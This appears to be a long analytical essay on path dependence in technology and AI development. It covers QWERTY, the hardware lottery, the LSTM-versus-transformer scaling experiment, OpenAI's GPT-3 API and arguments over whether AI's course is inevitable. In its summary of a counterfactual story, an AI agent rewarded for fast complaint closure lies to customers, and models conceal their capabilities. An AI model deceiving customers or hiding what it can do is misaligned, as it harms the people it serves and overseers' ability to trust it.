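The typewriter keyboard is the most famous and most disputed example of path dependence. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) explains that its inventor, Christopher Sholes, rearranged the keys by trial and error so that the metal type bars would jam less often. In 1880 the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Competitors soon sold typewriters that had no type bars to jam, some with layouts better suited to English.

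Touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, and schools taught it on QWERTY from the start. Offices then had reason to buy QWERTY machines, which trained typists could already use, and new typists had reason to learn the layout most offices had. Manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, but typists could not easily relearn, so by the mid-1890s the industry was moving to QWERTY. David concluded that the market had settled too early on the wrong system. The main evidence that it was wrong came from US Navy experiments in the 1940s, which suggested that retraining typists on a rival layout patented by August Dvorak would pay for itself within ten days.

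Liebowitz and Margolis tracked down the Navy report and criticised its methods in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996). In the experiment, 14 typists retrained on the Dvorak keyboard became 75 per cent faster, while 18 who had extra training on QWERTY became only 28 per cent faster. But the researchers calculated starting and finishing speeds differently for the two groups, and the different method for starting speeds alone cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. According to a later investigator, Earle Strong, Dvorak ran the experiment himself.

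Strong ran a more careful test for the US government in the 1950s. Ten typists retrained on the Dvorak keyboard for four hours a day, and took well over 25 days to regain their old QWERTY speed. They then improved more slowly than a matched group practising on QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis also point out that the Navy's figures imply a return on retraining of at least 2,200 per cent a year, which large employers would hardly have ignored.

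David's claim about retraining therefore fails, but his explanation of how QWERTY won holds up better. Puffert notes that Liebowitz and Margolis showed that rival machines won typing contests, but did not show that the makers of those machines offered enough training to match the schools that taught QWERTY. Puffert also cites the design expert Donald Norman, who estimates that QWERTY is about 10 per cent less efficient than the alternatives, while the studies that Liebowitz and Margolis prefer put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 per cent. Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, denies even that the layout was an accident, and finds that it and its foreign variants were highly efficient solutions to the problems of their time.

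The success of the QWERTY keyboard is plausible evidence that early events can decide which standard wins, though it does little to show that the winner is much worse than its rivals. Someone who thinks AI has settled on an inferior design needs separate evidence that a better one was available.

### Chips and software

In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is the best idea. The 2012 ImageNet network and the transformer both succeeded partly because they ran well on graphics chips. Critics of AGI as a research aim have since described a similar "goal lottery".

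In *Beyond Moore's Law*, Yazdanbakhsh (2025) warns that specialised AI chips could strengthen this momentum. If chip designers concentrate on transformers, these models become cheaper to run, so more researchers use them and the next chips suit them even better. A new chip can take two to three years to develop, while AI methods can change within weeks. Designers therefore have to guess early which methods will matter, and the dominant one is the safest guess.

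Yazdanbakhsh, who works at Google DeepMind, gives text diffusion as an example of a method that might lose out. In text diffusion, a model produces a rough version of a whole passage and refines it in steps. This might be better in the long run, though that is not a measured result. Yazdanbakhsh sees some hope in the many start-ups designing AI chips, and recommends chips that can run a wider range of methods, even if those chips are slightly less efficient.

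AI may also make it easier to leave the dominant hardware. Much of the cost of using an unfamiliar chip is writing software for it. If AI agents can quickly adapt existing programs to a new chip, one of the strongest reasons for staying with the old one weakens. But in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, Schieferdecker (2026) also expects new path dependencies, because whoever controls the AI systems that produce software gains power over everyone who needs it. A company that is able to change its chips could still be unable to change its AI supplier.

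### Benchmarks and the training of researchers

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing AI systems. It measures how good a system is now, not how good it could become with more work. In Arthur's second example, A would score 10 and B would score 4 on a benchmark at the start, and a laboratory that funded the winner would never discover that B improves faster. A new AI method faces the same problem when it competes with one that thousands of people have been improving for years.

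Benchmarks can also help an approach outside the mainstream. A neural network's results on the ImageNet benchmark in 2012 persuaded many researchers to abandon their earlier methods. In a more modest example from October 2025, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau reported that a network with only 7 million parameters had solved 45 per cent of the puzzles in the ARC-AGI-1 test. It beat several much larger language models of the time. The network was trained for puzzles of this kind and could not write an essay or a program, so its result supported specialised systems rather than a new general-purpose design.

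Researchers' training may also narrow the field. Mabrok (2026), in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, argues that doctoral students spend years mastering established methods and then have good reasons to keep using them. Reviewers have had the same training, and funders want early results that an unfamiliar approach often can't provide. Like the typists of the 1890s, researchers who switched would have to give up a skill they had worked to learn. Mabrok writes about science in general and does not measure how strong these effects are in AI.

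Some older evidence suggests that AI research has narrowed. In a 2020 study, Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos analysed the topics of AI papers and found that their diversity had stagnated in the preceding years. Research involving companies was less diverse than purely academic research, and more influential. This is consistent with a feedback loop, but researchers would also crowd into one area if it worked better than the others. The study also predates ChatGPT, so it doesn't cover the later boom's effect on the range of research.

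AI systems that do research could weaken the momentum behind a dominant method by exploring approaches that no human has time to learn, or strengthen it by reinforcing the methods that fill their training data. Mabrok discusses both possibilities. Laboratories could test which effect occurs by giving some research agents a fixed budget for unpopular methods and comparing their results with those of agents that are free to choose.

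### Investment and expectations

*The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) cites an estimate that the cost of training the leading AI models has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016. At that rate, costs rise about eightyfold in five years, and a single model will cost more than a billion dollars to train by 2027. The few organisations that can afford this have a strong interest in products that need very large models.

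The money already spent is probably a weaker source of lock-in than it looks. Puffert points out that old equipment, by itself, holds back change only until it wears out. Additions of AI computing capacity double every nine months, so about half of the capacity in use is less than nine months old. The industry has yet to buy most of the capacity it will own in two years, so buyers' expectations matter more than their existing equipment.

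David noted that a technology might win merely because buyers expected it to. The competition between VHS and Betamax video recorders in the 1970s and 1980s offers some support for this. Puffert cites a study by Michael Cusumano and colleagues, which found that manufacturers and distributors increasingly backed VHS because they saw others doing so and concluded that it would win. VHS also had real advantages, including a longer playing time.

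Something similar may be happening with AI infrastructure. Schön and colleagues quote a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey that data centres worldwide will need 171 to 219 gigawatts of power in 2030, up from about 60 in 2023, with AI accounting for around 70 per cent of capacity. Companies that believe such forecasts order chips and build power stations. If demand falls short of the forecasts, they will own a lot of idle equipment and will look for ways to use it, as BASF did after the First World War.

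A forecast can come true without having caused the outcome. Investors can't change the scaling laws, but they decide whether to fund the next larger model and whether to spend similar sums on an alternative. The loop between forecasts and funding can break quickly, because disappointed investors can withdraw their money much faster than a university can retrain its staff. Funding for AI fell sharply in the mid-1970s and again in the late 1980s after systems didn't perform as promised.

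Nuclear power shows why it is hard to tell whether the favoured technology was the best one. Puffert summarises Robin Cowan's argument that the light-water reactor became dominant because the United States already had a version for submarines and was in a hurry to demonstrate peaceful uses of nuclear energy during the Cold War. Engineers then gained so much experience with it that it remained the sensible choice for new power stations. Cowan thought other designs might have proved better with equal development, but none received it.

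## Three counterfactuals about AI's own history

We have no results showing how AI would have developed without a particular person, invention or decision, just as we have none for the untried reactors. People have tried to get around this by writing a story about the alternative history, experimenting on the technology that would have remained, and tracing today's products back to the decisions behind them.

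### A world without an AI safety movement

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned since the early 2000s that AI far more capable than people could destroy humanity, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later brought similar arguments to a much wider audience. An AI safety movement grew around these ideas. Some of its members now suspect that the movement sped up the technology they feared. Yudkowsky helped connect the founders of DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, with people who could fund them. Several founders of OpenAI and Anthropic started their companies partly because they worried about AI.

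David Manheim answered this suspicion with a story, *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline*, on 5 October 2025. In the story, Yudkowsky never talks to Bostrom, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis or OpenAI's Sam Altman. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell never begin to worry. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do not exist, and hardly anyone outside science fiction takes AGI seriously.

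Researchers still build the 2012 ImageNet network, and the transformer still comes out of work on machine translation. But nobody describes either as a step towards general intelligence, so companies buy graphics chips and refit their data centres years later than they really did. Cloud companies release the first large language models as a minor product, with capabilities somewhere between those of GPT-2 and GPT-3. They do not pay people to rank the models' answers, because they think customers are responsible for making the models behave well.

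By spring 2025 such models do much of the world's back-office work, and there has been no hype about them. Things go wrong in ordinary ways. A telephone company's agent, scored on how fast it closes complaints, falsely tells customers that an engineer has already visited and found no fault. The company apologises, vendors sell more monitoring software, and nobody calls for a pause. Hobbyists discover that larger models trained on much more text, some of it stolen, do far better. They can't afford to take this very far, but the large companies copy the idea and keep quiet about it.

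After that, events speed up. In 2026 a model the size of GPT-4 costs millions of dollars to train, compared with over a hundred million for the real GPT-4. By early 2027 companies are spending billions on models they keep for their own use. Outsiders think progress has stalled, partly because the models conceal what they can do. By 2028 the imagined world has mostly caught up with *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress, except that hardly anyone has worked on safety. Davidmanheim concludes that even without the safety movement, somebody would have noticed that scaling works, and that noticing it later would have made progress faster once it began.

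Davidmanheim acknowledges that none of this is evidence. The story can still be more or less plausible, and its biggest weakness is how many facts it changes. Removing Yudkowsky's conversations would not by itself stop Hinton from worrying, since Hinton raised the alarm in 2023 after seeing what large models could do. The story also changes the chip industry. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so its output limits how fast anyone can expand production. In the story, production problems during the pandemic and pressure from European competition authorities lead ASML to license its technology to Intel, Nvidia, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and others.

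These deals aren't obviously connected to anyone's views about AGI. But without them, a late rush for chips would run into shortages and spread out over several years. A reader therefore can't tell how much of the sudden ending follows from the missing safety movement and how much from the licensing.

The spending is also hard to believe. At the real growth rate in training costs, about 2.4-fold a year, going from five million dollars to a billion takes about six years, but the companies in the story do it in roughly one. They have to ignore scaling until 2026 because it doesn't interest them, then become convinced enough to raise their spending a hundredfold or more within months. Cheaper chips help only a little. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, a model that cost 100 million dollars to train in 2022 would cost 25 million in 2026. The rest of the saving would have to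 come from better methods, in a world where fewer people are looking for them.

Some details are inconsistent. During the pandemic, purchasing departments find that the models negotiate prices better than the median person, although the real GPT-3 was more capable and had no such reputation at the time. Later, the training text grows within months from trillions of tokens to quintillions. Training a model with a trillion parameters on a quintillion (10¹⁸) tokens would take about 6 × 10³⁰ operations, or 20 million times as many as GPT-3 took. The quintillion figure is probably a mistake, and the plot does not depend on it.

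The link between safety research and ChatGPT is stronger. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind who worried about safety did much of the early work on training models from human rankings, which OpenAI then used to make ChatGPT. Without these researchers, a popular chatbot might well have come later. A late start followed by a quick catch-up also has a precedent in AI. Neural networks were a decades-old idea when they displaced other methods of recognising images within a few years of the 2012 ImageNet result.

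Readers mostly objected that the real world would have changed much less. One guessed that without Yudkowsky, Bostrom or anyone like them, AI in 2025 would have been perhaps six months to a year behind, with different companies in the lead and less concern about catastrophe. Introductory philosophy courses already covered thinking machines, the chess computer Deep Blue had drawn wide public attention, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil was already predicting when computers would match people. Somebody else would have introduced founders to investors, perhaps a bit later. In a separate forum discussion, a participant estimated that safety-minded staff at OpenAI had sped up progress by six months to three years.

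Davidmanheim replied that such readers treat technology as predetermined, and gave the example of solar power, which people neglected for a couple of decades despite its promise. The comparison is not very close, because solar electricity was extremely expensive in those decades, but plenty of companies could have afforded the small models behind the 2020 scaling curves.

One coherent story is enough to answer the claim that a world without the safety movement must have been safer, because it describes a way that world might not have been. It can't show that such a world would have been more dangerous. To show that, Davidmanheim would need a reason to think the sudden ending is more likely than a slow one.

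Another reader suggested that Replika, which makes companion chatbots, would have discovered scaling on its own, since users would want their companions to write essays and check homework. Davidmanheim answered that Replika's early chatbots used an older type of network that scaled badly, and that the company soon replaced it with a model built on OpenAI's GPT-2. Researchers can test whether the older networks scaled that badly.

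### Training the older design again

Before the transformer, the leading network for text was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a 1997 design that reads one token at a time and keeps a running memory. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes on the same web text and compared how much compute each needed.

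They express the difference as a compute-equivalent gain, written f(C):

an old method with compute C does as well as a new method with compute C / f(C)

If an LSTM needs 10¹⁷ operations to reach a certain loss and a transformer needs 10¹⁶, the gain is 10. Earlier studies usually assigned each invention a fixed gain. Gundlach and colleagues let it vary with C, in case the gain is larger for someone with a bigger computer.

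The researchers trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million. They searched separately for each design's best learning rate, the setting that controls how much each training step changes the parameters. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs.

No model can predict text perfectly, so some loss is unavoidable. Gundlach and colleagues put this floor at 1.9 and fitted a curve to the loss above it:

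transformer: loss above the floor = 86.2 × C^−0.093

LSTM: loss above the floor = 39.7 × C^−0.067

Increasing compute tenfold removes about 19 per cent of the avoidable loss with a transformer and about 14 per cent with an LSTM. This difference compounds, so halving the avoidable loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute with a transformer and about 31,000 times as much with an LSTM.

The compute gap between the LSTM and the transformer widens with scale. To reach an avoidable loss of 3.4, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, and to reach 2.5 it needed 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gap of about 77 times at 2017 compute levels, above the 60 times and the 20 to 50 times that two earlier studies suggested. Extending the curves to a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations gives a gap of 352 times.

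By contrast, most improvements to the transformer after 2017 helped only a little, and about equally at every size. On a logarithmic scale, the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72 per cent of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct between 2012 and 2023. If that is right, recent AI had one very large technical branch point, and a counterfactual that removes almost any other single improvement to language model training will change little.

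### From a gap in compute to a delay in years

A counterfactual about history needs dates. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute behind notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. If an LSTM needs 77 times as much compute as a transformer, developers who had only LSTMs would have had to wait for budgets to grow 77-fold:

delay = ln(gap) / ln(4.1)

For a gap of 77 this is 4.34 / 1.41, or about 3.1 years.

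| Point of comparison | Gap in compute | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidable loss of 3.4 | 7.9 times | 1.5 years |
| Avoidable loss of 2.5 | 29 times | 2.4 years |
| Compute levels of 2017 | about 77 times | 3.1 years |
| Compute levels of 2023 (extrapolated) | 352 times | 4.2 years |

On this reckoning, a world with only LSTMs would have reached the level of the 2023 models in about 2027.

The figure of 352 is biased in favor of the LSTM because it assumes that developers split their compute between model size and training text in the best way for the LSTM, but followed the 2020 advice of Kaplan and colleagues for the transformer. Later research found that this advice led to models that were too large for the amount of text. With the best split for both designs, the gap is about 1,300 times and the delay is 5.1 years. Gundlach and colleagues do not know how many developers followed the advice.

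As a counterfactual, the experiment is much tidier than the quiet timeline because it removes one thing while keeping the text and the tokens the same, and anyone with a few GPUs can repeat it. However, it is doubtful whether its results show how AI's history would have gone.

The models were tiny. The largest transformer took about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations to train, by the rule of six operations per parameter and token, and the 2023 figure extends the curves to about 65,000 times that amount. Gundlach and colleagues therefore checked how their estimate of the total efficiency gain up to 2023 would change if the difference between the two exponents were 25 per cent smaller or larger. Their estimate was 3,360 times, equivalent to 5.8 years of budget growth at 4.1-fold a year. If the curves still have to match the measured results at 10¹⁶ operations, the total could be anything from 485 to 35,860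 times. This very large uncertainty about compute corresponds to a fairly small range of 4.4 to 7.4 years, provided that budgets keep growing at that rate.

Companies probably wouldn't have raised their compute budgets as quickly with LSTMs, because they raised them partly in response to the results they were getting, and LSTMs would have given them less for the money. If compute had only doubled each year, a 77-fold gap would have meant a delay of 6.3 years, and a 352-fold gap a delay of 8.5 years. A company might also have spent more to make up for a worse design, but investors seldom respond to disappointing results by providing more money.

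Another reason to expect a longer delay is that LSTMs use GPUs inefficiently, so the same number of operations would have taken longer and cost more. The calculation leaves this out because a compute-equivalent gain measures only the number of operations.

However, the experiment used a plain LSTM. It had a single layer, which did better than two in the tests, and Gundlach and colleagues deliberately left out later variants. Small changes in settings also mattered a great deal. LSTMs are usually trained with dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's units during training, but turning it off in a test on a small LSTM lowered the loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Researchers have spent years finding good settings for large transformers, but very few have done so for large LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues accept that a thorough search for better LSTM settings might narrow the gap or even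 change the slope of the curve.

Similarly, researchers thought for years that stochastic gradient descent, a simple training procedure, was much worse for transformers than the usual one. In a 2025 study, better settings nearly closed the gap.

### Substitutes for the transformer

The largest omission is that researchers would not have stayed with the LSTM if the transformer had not been invented. They already knew that the LSTM used graphics chips badly, and the hardware lottery favoured any design that used them well. In May 2017, a month before the transformer, a team at Facebook published a translation network that also processed all the positions in a sentence at once. Attention, the direct comparison of positions that is the transformer's main ingredient, had been added to older networks since 2014. Another team might well have kept attention and dropped the rest of those networks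 within a year or two.

Two later designs show that a model similar to an LSTM can be trained at least partly in parallel. State-space models carry a compressed summary of the text forward, as an LSTM does, but their mathematics lets a chip process many positions at once during training. Part of the xLSTM, a 2024 redesign by a group that includes one of the LSTM's inventors, can also train in parallel. Gundlach and colleagues tested neither design, so their experiment doesn't measure how much of the gap such designs would have closed.

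Suppose, as an invented example, that somebody had produced a substitute in 2019 that needed three times as much compute as a transformer. From then on, developers would have been about 0.8 years behind real history, compared with the 4.2 years in the table. The delay would have peaked just before the substitute appeared, then mostly disappeared as developers adopted it.

But the existence of these designs today does not prove that they would have existed without the transformer. Their inventors had the transformer as a target to match and could borrow from years of work on training it. On the other hand, they had to compete with it for researchers' attention and money, and without that competition someone might have developed these designs sooner. Nobody knows which effect is stronger, so the figures of three to four years are best read as the delay if nobody had found a good substitute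 and compute had grown at its actual rate.

The experiment also bears on the quiet timeline. At the smallest scale the transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, and Gundlach and colleagues point out that such an invention can look modest until someone tries it on a large computer. In a world that spent little on AI, researchers might have overlooked or set aside several good designs, and the benefits would have arrived together once budgets rose. This is a better argument for a late and sudden acceleration than cheaper chips, since four years of chip improvements would increase compute only about fourfold, equal to one year of growth at the real rate. The acceleration would still depend on someone paying for the large computers.

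A smaller result from the same study shows a risk in judging events by imagining history without them. Gundlach and colleagues replaced four parts of a modern transformer with older ones. Based on the effect of replacing each part alone, they expected the modern version to be 3.55 times as efficient as the one with all four older parts, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They compare this to putting a Ford Model T engine into a modern car, where it would probably run worse than it did in the Model T because nothing around it fits. Similarly, a historian who imagines history without one decision may overrate that decision's importance, because people made many of the later decisions to fit it.

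### Working backwards to GPT-3's API

Fletcher and Khan use critical pathway analysis to work backward from an outcome that needs explaining, such as the success of general-purpose chatbots. They ask what made it possible, then what made that possible, and so on. Each link has the form "A enables B". They weigh each step by its influence at the time and now. They also compare the pathways for commercial models with secret weights, models with public weights, and models that serve a single field or country.

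The three counterfactuals mix documented facts with speculation, using labels meant to distinguish the two. A "node" is a step in the chain that is based on something like a contract, a policy or a company's technical report. An "evidence anchor" is a documented event that supports part of the argument. A "hypothesis" is an interpretation used to raise questions for further testing.

For GPT-3's API, the node is OpenAI's documented choice to host the model instead of publishing it. The API gave OpenAI the control over misuse that it emphasised, and also let it set prices, limit use and collect data on what customers did. As an evidence anchor, Fletcher and Khan cite EleutherAI, an open research group that responded by trying to build a comparable model and a public dataset to train it on. They hypothesise that customers who built products on the API found it increasingly expensive to leave.

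They make their strongest statements later, when they discuss what OpenAI could have done instead. They argue that if it had published the weights, experiments would probably have gone faster and the field would have gained overall. The table sorts the main claims by how much support they have.

| Claim by Fletcher and Khan | Support | What would help to check it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 and kept the weights | Documents | Nothing further |
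| The decision provoked open alternatives | EleutherAI's project | Whether the same people had planned open models anyway |
| The API made customers dependent | Conjecture | How often customers changed supplier, and at what cost |
| Publishing the weights would have sped up research | Conjecture | What researchers did with open models that they could not do through an API |

The second and fourth claims are in tension. Fletcher and Khan regard every later open-weight model, including Meta's LLaMA series, as effectively a response to OpenAI's decision, and think these models have probably accelerated research. If so, publishing GPT-3 would have removed part of the reason for building them. Researchers would have had one very good open model sooner, but perhaps fewer groups would have learned to train their own.

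A step can also enable an outcome without being necessary for it. Google developed LaMDA, a conversational model, in 2021 and PaLM, another large model, in 2022. According to Fletcher and Khan, it published papers about both but held back from deploying them more widely. So even if OpenAI had published GPT-3, another leading company would still have kept its best models to itself.

Later events give a rough idea of how much the decision delayed open access. In July 2022, 25 months after OpenAI launched its API, BigScience published the weights of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. BigScience was an international research project that used a public supercomputer in France. BLOOM was about as large as GPT-3 but generally somewhat worse in English, so researchers who wanted an equally good open model had to wait a little longer. A delay of two years or slightly more is substantial in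 this field, but open access was not permanently lost.

OpenAI had considered publishing GPT-3 and had reasons not to. Fletcher and Khan note that publication might have conflicted with its agreement with Microsoft, which had invested a billion dollars in 2019. An author who imagines the full model's release therefore also has to change either the company's finances or its contract. A smaller change would use the fact that OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes. It could have published the second largest, with 13 billion parameters, while selling access to the largest. Many more outsiders could have afforded to run the smaller model, and OpenAI would have kept most of its commercial advantage. This would probably have changed less than the release Fletcher and Khan have in mind, but it is far more plausible.

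Fletcher and Khan argue that people chose the dominant path and that the alternatives were possible. They find that alternatives tended to succeed when they fitted a commercial opportunity, and that competition, the need for investment and the pressure to earn revenue squeezed out the others. This makes any single decision less important than it looks. If OpenAI had published GPT-3's weights, the same pressures would have applied to its next model, and the company might have started withholding weights in 2022 or 2023.

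The study's most ambitious counterfactual concerns Google. The company held LaMDA back because of worries about safety and its reputation, and about eighteen months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users in two months. Fletcher and Khan suggest that if Google had released LaMDA to the public in mid-2021, Anthropic would probably not exist. But by their own account, Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI and set up the company by February 2021, several months before the hypothetical release. An earlier Google chatbot could not have prevented the founding, though it might have made it harder for Anthropic to raise money.

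The narrower claim that Google could have started the chatbot boom about a year and a half early has better support. Google had the model, the computing power and more than enough users. It is less certain that the public would have taken to LaMDA as it did to ChatGPT. Google's first public chatbot, Bard, launched in 2023 with a small version of LaMDA and damaged the company's reputation, although Fletcher and Khan blame its rushed release.

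## Whether the path was inevitable

If Google had released LaMDA in 2021, the chatbot boom would still have come, but probably earlier and with a different company becoming famous. Whether that makes the rough course of AI development inevitable depends on what "inevitable" means. Calling a technology inevitable may mean that people will build it sooner or later, that they will build it before or after some other technology, that they will have it by about a certain date, or that it will take a certain form. Its form includes who owns it, what it is for and which rules apply to it.

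Nuclear technology shows how much these claims can differ. Physics settled part of the order, because a reactor had to exist before anyone could make the plutonium for a bomb. But governments chose to build the bomb before power stations by funding it during a war. The plutonium bomb came in 1945, and the first nuclear power station to supply a public grid opened in the Soviet Union in 1954. The form still varies by country. France gets about two thirds of its electricity from nuclear power and Germany shut its last reactors in 2023, although engineers in both countries know the same physics.

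The claim that people will build a technology sooner or later is the easiest to defend, but it contains very little information because it doesn't specify when. Suppose a feasible technology has a 2 per cent chance of appearing in any given year. The chance that it appears within 200 years is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 per cent, but it takes about 34 years to reach even odds. With a 20 per cent chance each year, it takes about three. Both technologies are almost certain to appear eventually, but the first is likely to take decades longer.

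The claim that a technology will exist eventually is weaker than the claim that it will exist by 2035, and neither establishes what form it will take. For example, London and Chicago both had electric power early in the twentieth century, but their systems were very different.

### Mechanize's argument

The boldest recent case for inevitability is *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), by the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all work. It compares humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water still reaches the valley floor. The founders expect "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order, in roughly the same way", whatever anyone chooses. They claim much less about dates, since they accept that barriers cause delays and that a company can speed up development.

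Their argument has four steps:

1. Each invention depends on earlier ones. Once those exist, somebody soon makes the next one, and often several people do so independently.
2. Civilisations that had no contact with each other arrived at similar technologies, so there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.
3. Societies can delay or regulate a technology that offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages, but they cannot do without it.
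4. AI that can do every human job is a technology of this kind.

They conclude that full automation is coming, and that the only real choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to do so. The last two steps of their argument alone would show that somebody will build it. The first two support the broader claim about order and form.

### Simultaneous invention

Barnett and colleagues quote the sociologist Robert Merton, who thought that discoveries are normally made by more than one person independently and that those made only once need a special explanation. For example, in 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered how to make aluminium by passing a current through aluminium oxide dissolved in molten cryolite. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Lawyers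 for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost the same telephone on 14 February 1876.

These cases are good evidence that a technology seldom depends on one inventor. They are weaker evidence that people make every invention as soon as it is feasible, because a list of multiple discoveries leaves out everything that nobody discovered. Suppose that an average of two teams independently reach each feasible invention within a decade, with the number following a Poisson distribution. The chance that no team reaches a given invention is then e⁻², or about 14 per cent. The chance that exactly one team does is 27 per cent, and the chance that two or more do is 59 per cent. More than two thirds of the inventions made in that decade would be multiples, as Merton says, even though about one in seven feasible inventions would have been missed.

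In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, a co-founder of the AI start-up Workshop Labs, gives examples of long gaps in technological progress. Greek craftsmen built a geared astronomical computer in the second century BC, and nobody made a machine of similar complexity again until at least the fourteenth century AD. Builders also lost the recipe for Roman concrete for well over a thousand years.

For AI, Barnett and colleagues infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first existed around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, only about two years later. But the amount of computing power such a model needs depends on the methods available. Without the transformer or a good substitute, the starting date would have been about four years later, according to the estimate in the previous section. The supply of chips also depended on people's choices, since Nvidia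 made more of them partly because AI companies were buying them.

A two-year gap shows only that OpenAI was quick. Google and Anthropic each had a comparable model within about a year of GPT-4's release in March 2023, which is better evidence that others would have done the same, although by then they knew it could be done.

Drago points to choices that sped AI up and that a company interested only in profit might not have made. Google published the transformer, donors funded OpenAI as a non-profit, and OpenAI released ChatGPT although most of its staff did not expect it to succeed. Drago believes that such decisions brought general intelligence decades closer. But the transformer was probably the most important invention among these examples, and the estimates for it suggest a speedup of years rather than decades. The examples also concern only when general intelligence arrives, which Barnett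 and colleagues concede that people can change.

### Civilisations without contact

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he met the Aztecs, whose society had developed separately from his own for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues point out that both societies still had irrigation, terraced fields, rectangular street grids, currency, monumental stone buildings, hereditary nobles, tax officials and professional armies. They compare this to the eyes of vertebrates and octopuses, which evolved separately but work in much the same way.

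Fewer of these cases are independent than the long list suggests. Spain, for example, got zero from India by way of the Arab world. Peoples across Europe, Asia and North Africa had exchanged ideas for millennia, so for many of these technologies there are only two histories to compare, those of the Old World and the Americas. Even these two can differ greatly in their dates. Iron smelting was common in the Near East by about 1000 BC, but nobody in the Americas was doing it in 1519. A claim about convergence is not much use for thinking about the next ten years if it allows for a delay of 2,500 years.

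The wheel is Drago's best counterexample. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but had no carts, wagons or potter's wheels. They did have roads, since the Maya built paved causeways, one of them more than sixty miles long. Historians often attribute the absence of wheeled transport to a lack of animals that could pull a cart. Drago replies that wheelbarrows and handcarts need no animals, and that the Incas loaded goods onto llamas but never harnessed them to anything. So either societies have some choice about which technologies to pursue, or they do not always find the best one.

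A defender of Mechanize could answer that carts were not worth making in those places, especially on steep Andean paths. That may be true, but it weakens the second step of the argument, because societies would then converge only where their circumstances are alike. People can change some circumstances, such as laws and subsidies. Even a shared invention can have very different effects. Printers in China had movable type about four centuries before Gutenberg, but a script with thousands of characters made it much less useful to them than to Europeans.

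### Cloning, nuclear power and nuclear weapons

The third step of the argument matters most for AI policy because it is a claim about which technologies people can refuse. Barnett and colleagues give several examples of failed control. Catholic monarchs censored printers but could not stop Protestantism, smugglers took British machine designs abroad despite an export ban, and American restrictions on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s. They then address the obvious exceptions.

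They accept that human cloning looks like a real case of restraint. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, many countries banned the cloning of people, and there is still no confirmed case. They reply that a clone takes decades to grow up, so a country that allowed cloning would gain nothing from it for a long time, and a single generation of restraint proves little. This is a fair answer if the question is whether a technology will eventually exist. But someone worried about the pace of AI would regard a thirty-year delay as a huge success, even if it ended eventually. Restraint has been easy with cloning, though, because hardly anyone had much to gain by breaking the ban.

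One argument is that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, oil and gas do the same job at a similar cost. This explanation fits the facts quite well, and it implies that whether people can refuse full automation depends on whether something else could do most of its job.

Nuclear weapons have no substitute, so Barnett and colleagues treat them as the real test. The United States built the bomb, and the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China followed within twenty years, which supports the claim about existence. The spread of the weapons was much less predictable. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but today only nine do. South Africa built six and dismantled them. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. Some countries held back because an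 ally's weapons protected them, which is a kind of substitute, but governments had to negotiate those alliances and the accompanying treaties.

Individuals mattered too. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. The existence of the missiles did not determine what happened that night, though nobody can say that Petrov alone prevented a war, because other people would have had to act before the Soviet Union fired anything.

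How long a control on a technology lasts may depend on what people need in order to copy it. Foreigners paid enormous prices for silk, yet China kept its production from spreading west for centuries because making silk required live silkworms as well as knowledge. Encryption software was harder to control because people needed only a network connection to copy it. AI has something in common with both, since anyone can copy a model's weights once they leak, but training the next leading model requires chips that only a few factories can make.

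### Building something else first

Differential technological development means deliberately speeding up some technologies relative to others, usually so that protection arrives before danger. People may well build both, so the aim is to change the order. Suppose that criminals will have AI that breaks into hospital computers in 2030, and hospitals will have AI that keeps it out in 2033. If a government pays to bring the defence forward to 2029, it removes three years of exposure, even though the attackers' tool still arrives in 2030. Drago observes that people can make bigger shields without making bigger arrows. This separation may be harder with software, because finding a flaw takes much the same skill whether the aim is to exploit it or repair it.

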